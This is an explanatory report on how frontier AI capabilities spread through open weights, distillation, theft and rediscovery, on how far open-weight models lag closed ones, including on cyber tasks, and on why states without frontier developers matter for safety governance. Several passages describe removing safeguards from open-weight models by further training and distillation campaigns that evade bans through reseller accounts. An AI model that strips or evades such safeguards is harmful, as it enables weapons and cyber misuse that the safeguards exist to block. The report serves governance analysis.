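# The spread of frontier AI models and the case for including non-leading states in safety governance

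## What is the argument for including states that do not build frontier models?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability any developer has reached at the time. A few companies, almost all in the United States or China, build nearly all of these models. People in every other country are still affected by what the models can do, including what criminals and hostile governments can do with them, but their own governments have no frontier developer at home to regulate. Since the British government held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, officials and researchers have disagreed about how much these governments should take part in international work on AI safety. One practical argument for including them is that the dangerous abilities of frontier models will reach their territory, and nobody can manage the danger without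 their help.

### Models, weights and safeguards

A model is "frontier" only until other developers move past it. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, was a frontier model when it came out in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) loosely defines frontier AI as AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced systems of the day.

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, its weights, until it gives useful answers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, so a developer's main decision about access is whether to publish them. An open-weight model, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, published in January 2025, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude 4, stays under its developer's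 control, and users send it requests over the internet. Journalists often call open-weight models "open source", but most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but can't repeat its training.

Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Lawmakers sometimes use it to define the frontier. Senate Bill 53, a 2025 California law, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. Training at the largest scale costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running a finished model costs far less, though some models are still too large to run on a home computer.

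Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring developers use to try to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through their own testing that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon. On a closed model, some of this protection runs on the developer's servers, where users cannot change it. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the filters, and can train it a little further on harmful examples until it stops refusing. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues judge safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models.

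### What spreads, and to whom

Writers on AI borrowed the word "proliferation" from nuclear arms control. They use it for several developments, which differ greatly in how much control the original developer keeps.

The mildest form of spread is growth in the number of people who use a model through its developer's own service. Bengio and colleagues put the number of weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. In some countries over half the population uses AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably still under a tenth. However many people use the service, the developer can monitor it for abuse, close accounts, fix a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model. A government that wants something stopped knows which company to contact, even if that company is in another country.

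When many people hold a model's weights, there may be no single party to contact if something goes wrong. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which will deter casual users, but a determined person will find a copy elsewhere. The developer also loses sight of what people do with the model, and one person who removes the safeguards can share the altered copy with everyone else. Tse and colleagues wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights itself, so these are admissions from a company with an interest in openness. They also note that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial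 compute and skill, so people who can download the same model are not equally able to use it. They expect the danger at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

Proliferation can also mean that more actors can train an equally capable model themselves, without anyone else's weights. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, contrasted two futures. In "Big Compute", dangerous models come only from huge data centres that regulators can find and count. In "Proliferation", developers get similar abilities from smaller models that are easier to train unnoticed. He cited a projection that the cost of training a model to any fixed level of capability would fall about a thousandfold in five years, but warned that progress in shrinking models might stall. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a theoretical model in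 which each extra unit of compute brings less improvement than the one before, so the lead of very large models over cheap ones shrinks until actors with little capital can reach frontier capabilities too.

In the strict sense, proliferation is growth in the number of actors who can use or build a model of a given capability outside the original developer's control. This includes wider possession of the weights and independent training, but not wider use of a company's service. Because the definition concerns a fixed level of capability, a country's companies may fall further behind the frontier every year and still contribute to proliferation by obtaining, after some delay, a model that can do whatever alarmed people about an earlier frontier model. The length of that delay for open-weight models, called the capability lag, is a separate question.

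### Leading and non-leading states

The leading states are the United States and China. The other 190 or so countries are non-leading states, which have very little in common except that they are far from frontier development.

The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips, so the Dutch government has a say in which countries can manufacture those chips. The United Arab Emirates has capital, energy and a plan to host some of the world's largest data centres. India has more than a billion potential users and one of the world's largest pools of software engineers, which gives its government bargaining power with foreign AI companies that want to sell there. Sierra Leone has fewer than ten million people, many of them without electricity at home, and AI companies are unlikely to change a product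 to keep that market. People in Freetown can still download the same open-weight models as people in California, though they will have more trouble finding the hardware to run them.

Countries such as India and the Netherlands are often called middle powers, a term that international relations scholars have never defined precisely. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, August 2026) defines an AI middle power by its position in the industry rather than its wealth. It is a jurisdiction that currently hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate a model at the point of creation, but whose market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. This definition adapts an earlier one that covered only the most advanced economies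 outside the United States and China. The earlier definition would have excluded Kenya and Nigeria, where lawmakers are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample. The twenty jurisdictions include India and the Emirates. The Netherlands is covered only as a member of the European Union, which is counted as the twentieth jurisdiction, and Sierra Leone is not included.

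France and Canada are boundary cases because each has a company that trains and releases general-purpose models (Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada). Schwab and colleagues took their dividing line of 10²⁶ training operations from the California law. By published third-party estimates, neither company had trained a model at or above that threshold by 30 July 2026, so both countries stayed in the sample. The threshold measures compute rather than capability, and applying it relies on outsiders' estimates. A single larger training run at Mistral would take France out of the category without changing the French market or French diplomacy. French regulators, unlike Kenyan ones, can also summon a domestic developer.

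Schwab and colleagues' definition also leaves out technology. It names only markets, regional influence and regulation, but Dutch influence over AI comes from a chipmaking machine. A broader definition works better here: a middle power is a non-leading state with enough market size, technology or diplomatic weight to influence the leading states or their companies.

### The argument in four steps

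The case for including non-leading states runs as follows.

1. The capabilities of frontier models spread beyond the control of the companies that first developed them.
2. Some of those capabilities can cause serious harm across borders, for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons.
3. The leading states cannot prevent that harm alone.
4. Other states must therefore take part in governing the risk.

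The claims about spread and about harm often appear together. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), risks spread internationally and irreversibly once a developer releases weights, and safeguards are relatively easy to remove, so managing the misuse of open-weight models is "a shared international interest". This doesn't show that other states need to take part, because Washington and Beijing might protect everyone's interest by themselves. The third step of the argument is the claim that they would not.

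CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives the usual reasons in its textbook. No country has a monopoly on AI development, so strict rules in the United States would still leave developers elsewhere free to release a dangerous system, and the harm could reach any country. The textbook quotes James Cleverly, who as British foreign secretary defended China's invitation to Bletchley by saying that the British public could not be safe "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech". His argument is for including a leading state, so it does not extend to Kenya or Peru, where nobody is training a frontier model. The case for including those countries has to rest on what happens after training: who downloads the weights, where the data centres are, and whose police can reach the person misusing the model.

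Some of the wording in the four steps is ambiguous. "Alone" could mean one leading state acting without the other, as CeSIA means it, or the two acting together with all their chips, cloud companies and diplomatic pressure. The conclusion follows only if the two together would also fall short, and if help from other states would reduce the risk enough to justify the effort of getting it. "Other states" could mean all of them, a couple of dozen middle powers, or the handful with chip equipment and large data centres. Nearly every state has to join if AI safety is a weakest-link problem, in which everyone is only as protected as the least careful participant allows. Otherwise, a smaller group may be enough.

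The four steps do not appeal to fairness. Many people want non-leading states included because those who bear the risks of a technology ought to have a say in it. That argument is independent of the four steps, so someone who rejects the third step could still want every government included. Adan, in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, weighs the arguments for and against inviting these countries to talks that developed countries host, and finds that people underrate the arguments in favour. Schwab and colleagues observe that much AI policy in their sample aims at a fair share of the benefits, through access to compute, skills and local-language models, and that many governments find this more pressing than the risk.

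### What it means to take part

A government can take part by being consulted, by being bound, or by being able to carry out what it has agreed to.

Consultation gives states a chance to be heard, through an invitation, a draft to comment on or a nominee on a panel. The advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report* has nominees from India, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, but the published list includes none from Sierra Leone. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the report makes no policy recommendations. Summits work in a similar way on a larger scale. GIGA, the German Institute for Global and Area Studies, counts participants from more than 100 countries at the Paris summit of February 2025, compared with 30 at Bletchley. Despite the wider attendance, the Paris summit imposed no binding obligations on any government. Sixty-two countries signed its statement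 on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and the United Kingdom declined.

The impact of an international governance body depends on states adopting its standards or agreeing to monitoring, according to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). A state bound by an international agreement accepts duties and some consequence for breaking them. These duties can also apply to a country with no frontier developer, covering what it imports, what runs in its data centres and to whom its companies sell equipment. In civil aviation, states keep out flights from jurisdictions that lack certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) covers a similar proposal for AI, under which a state that wanted certification would have to restrict its trade in AI products with uncertified states. Certified states that build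 no frontier models would therefore have obligations as customers.

Carrying out such duties takes people and equipment. A government that promises to report serious AI incidents needs staff who can recognise them, and one that promises to check what runs in its data centres needs engineers and a legal right of entry. Rich states could help supply some of this through benefit sharing, which means giving other states access to models, compute, skills or income, often in return for accepting safety rules. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis) distinguishes between sharing resources, sharing access and sharing profits. A share of the profits might persuade a finance ministry to sign an agreement but leave the country with nobody who can test a model, whereas compute and training for local engineers could both encourage the country to sign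 and help it test models.

A state can have any one of these forms of inclusion without the others. The Dutch government already licenses exports of advanced lithography machines without needing an AI treaty. Sierra Leone could attend every summit and sign every agreement and still have no laboratory in which to examine a model. The four-step argument depends on states acting at home, which requires both an obligation and the means to meet it. Consultation contributes indirectly, to the extent that governments comply more readily with rules they helped to write.

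## How do frontier capabilities leave the companies that developed them?

A government's options for dealing with a dangerous capability depend partly on how the capability reached its territory. The developer may have published a model's weights. A rival may have distilled the model by training a weaker one on its answers. Someone may have stolen the weights or the know-how behind them, or engineers elsewhere may have worked out the same methods themselves. These routes differ in how much the recipient still has to supply and in whether the original developer can notice or undo the transfer. A company can also combine routes by distilling a closed model and then publishing the new model's weights.

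### Publishing the weights

When a developer publishes a model, recipients get all of it and need only the hardware and skill to run it. Many users don't need their own hardware, because cloud companies download popular models and run them for paying customers. The developer, the cloud company and the customer can be in three different countries.

People start copying a model's files as soon as they appear on Hugging Face or a similar site. Some post them on other sites or file-sharing networks. Others publish modified versions, compressed to run on cheaper hardware or trained further for a particular language or trade. A search for the original files will miss many of these versions because their weights, and often their names, have changed. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Hugging Face held more than 200,000 text-generation models by mid-2025. Five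 of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old.

To recall a model, its developer would have to find every copy, including those on private disks with no internet connection, and get each holder to delete it. Releasing a corrected version doesn't solve the problem, because nobody has to install it. Users can also remove a model's safeguards, and licence terms are a poor substitute for them. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's models were allegedly used in Chinese military work even though its licence prohibited military use.

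Governments therefore have most of their influence before release, and the developer's home government has more than any other. Governments with large markets also have some. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models concentrates on safeguards and documentation before release because monitoring an open-weight model afterwards is difficult. Once the weights are released, each government can deal only with the users and hosting companies in its own jurisdiction. If a French court ordered a French company to delete a model, a host in Brazil could keep serving it.

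### Who publishes, and on what assessment

In late 2026, Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Z.AI's GLM series and the models of DeepSeek and Alibaba. The developer's home government is therefore usually China's.

Some developers say they publish to support open science and widen access to technology. Some believe that public scrutiny finds safety faults that internal testing misses. Özcan and colleagues add that a company can give away one capability to win users and raise demand for its other products. Mistral presents open weights as a way for France to gain independence in AI. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that secrecy gives only a short lead and that publishing helps attract talented staff. A company behind the frontier also gives up less by publishing, since fewer customers would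 pay a premium for its closed service.

The Chinese government supports open release for now. In September 2026 its Commerce Ministry said that China encourages the practice and that companies everywhere, including American ones, may use Chinese models (Global Times, *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*). A year earlier, Özcan and colleagues had asked whether Beijing might come to see open release as giving away a strategic asset. If it did, the supply of strong open-weight models could shrink quickly, even without an international agreement.

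Developers have no common standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous to publish. As its main example, *Beyond the Binary* compares two models from 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might give substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek had published the weights of R1 with few constraints, and after an update that May, R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on aggregate capability benchmarks. The comparison is limited evidence because a model can beat another on general benchmarks and still contain less knowledge about pathogens, and Anthropic had not disclosed the tests behind its warning. Anthropic also keeps the weights of all its Claude models closed, so the warning does not explain why Opus 4 stayed closed.

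The other cases, which are harder to dismiss, concern what companies did before release. Meta published Llama 4 without any public assessment against its own safety framework. Mistral had a framework for moderating users' inputs but no further capability testing. OpenAI, by contrast, said it would test its planned open-weight model under the same framework as its closed ones, then delayed the release for safety reasons. These safety measures were all voluntary, and no outsider could verify them.

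Practice has changed a little since then. Z.AI has helped write a risk framework for open-weight models. But the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026 and found that its safeguards did not block requests to develop software exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

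### Distillation

A company that distils a rival's model sends it a very large number of prompts, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The company gets a sample of the rival model's behaviour, but not its weights, code or training data. It must also have a competent model to train, compute, engineers and some means of access to the rival's model. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper versions for customers, and the dispute is about distilling someone else's model against the terms of service.

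A developer can detect some distillation attacks because, while one prompt asking for a careful data analysis looks like ordinary work, tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts look suspicious. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the company caught the Chinese developer MiniMax while its campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

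It is hard to stop rivals from distilling a model, which means training their own model on its answers. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so buyers there go through resellers, who replace banned accounts with new ones. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at a time and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' traffic. Rivals can also buy logs of other people's conversations with a model, as Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out. The original developer then sees only its legitimate customers. Even when a developer bans an account, the rival keeps the answers it has already saved.

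### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. Its first statement, in February, named three Chinese developers, and its June letter to two US senators named Alibaba. Its longer September account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers campaigns by seven laboratories. The June figures come from Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026).

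| Accused developer | Exchanges with Claude alleged | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not stated | Anthropic, February |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | not stated | Anthropic, February |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | not stated | Anthropic, February |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | Music Business Worldwide, June |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | Anthropic, September |
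| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | Anthropic, September |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Anthropic, September |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so the totals cannot be added together. The number of exchanges is also only a rough measure of how much training data was collected. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models' work, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Some of the traffic may therefore have been ordinary customer questions that were never used for training.

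Other American companies have made similar complaints. OpenAI told a congressional committee on 12 February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, testified to Congress in April that Google and xAI had made such accusations too.

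On 8 September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) took up the accusation, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It said the Chinese government was probably aware and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Some of the dates conflict. The report lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek could have used the two US models for later versions of V3, but not within the period given. The models listed for Moonshot include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use.

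The accused companies have said very little. None of the three named in February had replied when TechInformed reported the story. In June, Alibaba did not answer the Chinese newspaper Global Times, as Chen and Zhang (2026) acknowledged in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. In September, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to AP, according to its report *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

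China's Commerce Ministry replied for the companies. It called the charges groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique used worldwide, and said American companies' own research reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models. That last point has some support, since Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. But Moonshot publishes its models for others to use, while Anthropic forbids what it says Moonshot did. In the reply as Global Times printed it, the ministry also complained about "overly broad" geographic restrictions in American user agreements but did not address the alleged fake accounts.

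Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's counts, which come from its own records. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, corroboration by industry partners. It also has a stake in the matter, since its June letter asked Congress to penalise the Chinese laboratories and tighten their access to advanced chips. Large-scale distillation is likely, because several American companies and three agencies make similar accusations. The exact numbers, and the claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development, remain allegations.

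### How much capability does distillation transfer?

Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, distillation brought large gains in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model can come closer to dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the answers it was trained on hardly touch on those subjects, because general reasoning helps with almost every task. The distilled model does not inherit the original model's safeguards.

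Tests of Kimi K3, however, suggest that distillation may not pass on all of a model's capabilities. US officials say Moonshot trained K3 partly on answers from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. On a set of 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, K3 averaged 32.2 per cent, against 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. It never gained full control of the target system, which the American models did on 20 of the 41. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive requests, so a training set built from Claude's output would contain few answers to them. The institutes tested the American models with those filters switched off, revealing abilities that ordinary users and distillers could not reach.

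These findings are compatible. K3 also completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten runs, so general skill, whatever its source, does carry over to offensive work to some degree. The gap could also have other causes, such as less compute or less training on security problems. Isolating the effect of distillation would require training K3 again without Claude's answers and comparing the two versions, which only Moonshot could do. On present evidence, distillation saves a follower time and money, while filters on the original model may keep some of the most specialised abilities from being copied.

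### Which governments can act on distillation

The US government can restrict access to the model being copied. *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* (Kundu, 2026) reports that two days after Anthropic sent its June letter, the Commerce Department restricted the company's Mythos and Fable models over fears that China would exploit them, and Anthropic disabled public access to both worldwide. Customers in countries that had no part in the dispute also lost access. Distillation itself is harder for Washington to restrict. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that existing US export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale.

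Beijing could order Chinese companies to stop distilling, but it denies that they have done anything wrong. Other governments may be able to act against some of the intermediaries. Most of the 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one Moonshot network appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, where the authorities could investigate the use of stolen cards and credentials if the operators were there. European regulators may also have grounds to act because, by Anthropic's account, many of the forwarded conversations came through services popular in the United States and Europe, and some contained names, email addresses and company data. Each of these governments could make distillation slower or more expensive, but none could take back what a company had already learned from it.

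### Theft of weights and know-how

Someone who steals a closed model's weights gets what they would get by downloading an open model, except that the stolen model may be at the frontier. They still need hardware to run it. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice the theft, and a state that stole a model would have strong reasons to keep it secret. Publicly known leaks are therefore an unreliable guide to how often theft happens. In one known leak, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them on the message board 4chan.

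The best-known public assessment of security at AI laboratories is a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. It lists 38 ways attackers could try to steal a company's model weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the building. It also defines five levels of security, ranging from one that should stop amateurs to one that should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND concluded that defending against the strongest attackers would take years of further investment.

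That assessment is now more than two years old, and companies have reason not to publish the details of their defences. Anthropic was fairly open about the limits of its defences when it tightened security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The new measures included caps on how fast data can leave its systems, which slow down the copying of very large files. The measures were meant to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers, and Anthropic said expressly that they did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

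Kembery divides the ingredients of AI development into algorithms, data and compute. Stolen know-how is less useful to a recipient who lacks the others, because someone who copies a training method still needs the data, compute and staff to use it. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the chips and software Google uses to train its models, while he was secretly working with companies in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Much know-how also leaves lawfully when employees change jobs. California, where several of the leading laboratories are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

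The developer's home government can prosecute thieves, set security standards and warn companies about foreign intelligence services, but it may need help abroad. A company that serves a closed model from a data centre in the United Arab Emirates has to keep a working copy of the weights there, so their security depends partly on Emirati law and on who can enter the building. If the thief works for a government, that government is unlikely to prosecute.

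### Rediscovery

Engineers who rediscover a method learn from the original developer only that it works, but this helps them decide where to focus their effort. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. It published the model's high scores in mathematics and coding but did not explain the training in detail. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which reasoned in a similar way, along with a paper describing how it had trained the model.

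The distillation dispute is partly about whether R1 counts as rediscovery. The US agencies say DeepSeek used data distilled from American models to train R1, and Mahmood points out that DeepSeek's paper describes using external data. Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, credits the country's progress to technological self-reliance. Anthropic argued in February that observers who can't see the distillation mistake copied progress for innovation and wrongly conclude that chip controls have failed. AP quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that because Chinese companies distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us".

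A laboratory can train on answers from a rival's model and also improve its own methods, and the finished model does not show how much each contributed. Bessent's conclusion would follow only if Chinese developers could only copy. Cutting off the supply of answers would be a better test, because developers who depended on distillation would fall behind, while those who understood the methods would continue after some delay.

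Late starters also benefit as training gets cheaper. Kembery cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 13 months. He also raises the possibility of a "slipstream effect", in which frontier models help researchers find more efficient methods, making it cheaper for others to reach the same abilities.

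The original developer has nothing to detect here, and nobody has broken a law or a contract. The new developer's own government can regulate it directly. Other governments can try to deny it chips or data-centre capacity if these come from places they control.

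## How long does it take for a frontier capability to become freely available?

Estimates for 2026 put the best open-weight models two to ten months behind the best closed ones. The estimates differ partly because open-weight developers catch up faster in some subjects than in others, but much of the difference comes from how researchers measure the lag.

### A worked example

Researchers measure the lag by taking an open-weight model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks, and finding the first closed model that scored at least as high. The lag is the time between the two models' releases.

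Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, whose weights were published on 20 April 2026, scored 151.60. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had fallen just short with 150.00. The first closed model to score higher than K2.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, with 153.45. K2.6 came out 153 days after Gemini 3 Pro, a lag of about five months.

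Small errors in the scores can change this result greatly. If K2.6 had scored 1.7 points lower, its match would have been GPT-5 and the lag would have been more than eight months. An error of that size is quite possible, since Epoch's uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from 148.44 to 159.28.

Epoch's published figure is an average that tries to allow for this. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To judge significance, they resampled their benchmark results many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. The average lag was four months under this rule, which favours open-weight models, and six months when Epoch required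 the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the leading model's.

### Months and points

Epoch also measured the gap in points and found that it averaged 8, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so at that rate of progress an 8-point gap would mean a lag about twice as long as the four months Epoch reports.

One reason for the mismatch is the 5 per cent rule, which shortens the gap in months but doesn't change the gap in points. Another is that the frontier moves in jumps. On the day Moonshot released K2.6, it was 6.1 points behind OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to almost 7.8 points while the lag grew by three days. The lag in months depends on when closed models passed K2.6's score, which was the previous November, while the gap in points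 depends on how good closed models are now. A sudden advance by a closed developer therefore widens the gap in points at once, but it lengthens the lag only if open-weight developers then take longer than usual to match it.

In October 2025, Epoch AI reported an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The increase from 7 points to 8 is weak evidence that the gap has widened, because Epoch recalculates the whole index as new results come in. For example, o3 scored about 144 in the October table and 147.27 in the May table, where it was less than 3 points below GPT-5. The increase from three months to four is also weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind, because the first average covers January 2023 to October 2025 and the second covers only five months.

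Epoch warns that both of its estimates may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and the index leaves out models without enough public results, including unreleased ones.

### The lag on cyberattacks

A government may worry more about one dangerous skill, such as carrying out cyberattacks, than about average ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the British AI Security Institute (AISI), is the most detailed comparison for that skill. AISI tested two open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and cryptography. The easiest would suit a data analyst who knows little about security, while the eight hardest require at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million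 tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also gave each model ten runs at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the cyber frontier.

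AISI's range of four to seven months combines these results. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months. AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them, and it can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly overstated their lag.

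AISI compared costs as well, using the prices that developers advertise:

| Open-weight model | Closed model | Cost of a 100-million-token attack run | Cost of a task both always solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $46 against $85 | $6.12 against $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | $1.19 against $85 | $0.28 against $12.50 |

The figures in the last column are the fairer comparison, because V4-Pro's cheap attack runs also achieved less. Even by those figures, an attacker could try a task more than forty times with V4-Pro for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5. AISI did not use the developers' own services to run the open-weight models, so real costs may differ.

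Other researchers have found lags near the top of AISI's range. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a 291-task study by the safety research firm Lyptus Research that put open-weight models about 5.7 months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October 2026 that Z.AI's newer GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on a cyber version of Epoch's index, matching a score closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

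Counting back from October gives March or April 2026. In April, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. GLM-5.3 may therefore have reached only the level before those jumps. AISI had cautioned in July that its figures could not predict whether open-weight developers would match the jumps.

### Why the estimates differ

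The measured lag between closed and open-weight models depends most on whether the benchmarks are public or private. Developers can train on a public benchmark's questions, or on close imitations, and raise a model's score without making it much better at anything else. In May 2026, data on 17 benchmarks, mostly from Epoch's collection, showed open-weight models four to six months behind closed models on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. The lag is the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model doing the same, with scores usually set five percentage points apart.

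The private figure is also imperfect. Some of the private questions have probably leaked, and no benchmark includes every important model, so estimating the lag requires judging whether an untested model would have reached a given score sooner. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. Private benchmarks may therefore exaggerate the lag somewhat, but a model's results on questions its developer has not seen are still a better guide to how it will handle a new task.

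Distillation could produce a similar gap between test scores and useful ability, because a distilled model may do well on familiar kinds of question and less well on others. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, the blogger thezvi treats such a model's benchmark results as a ceiling on its quality, partly for this reason. He says that GLM-5.2 was distilled from Claude and generalises less well, but that one can argue it is only four to seven months behind, setting aside those points and the Mythos models.

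The measured gap also depends on how models are tested. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 in spring 2026 and concluded that open-weight models were falling further behind. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, trace much of the gap to three of CAISI's nine benchmarks, one of them private and another scored differently from its public leaderboard. They also object that both CAISI and Epoch test models with very simple tools and a fixed allowance of tokens, even though developers train their models to work inside much better software. Brand and Lambert disagree about which models this setup hurts more, and Brand thinks the best open-weight models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

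Token limits can change test results considerably. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3-Codex could complete about half of the tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours when it was limited to two million tokens. With ten million, it could complete about half of the tasks that take 10.5 hours. A test with a low token limit may therefore understate a closed model's advantage on long tasks. AISI's simulated attack gives some support to this, since GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 through the early steps and would have looked more capable in a shorter test.

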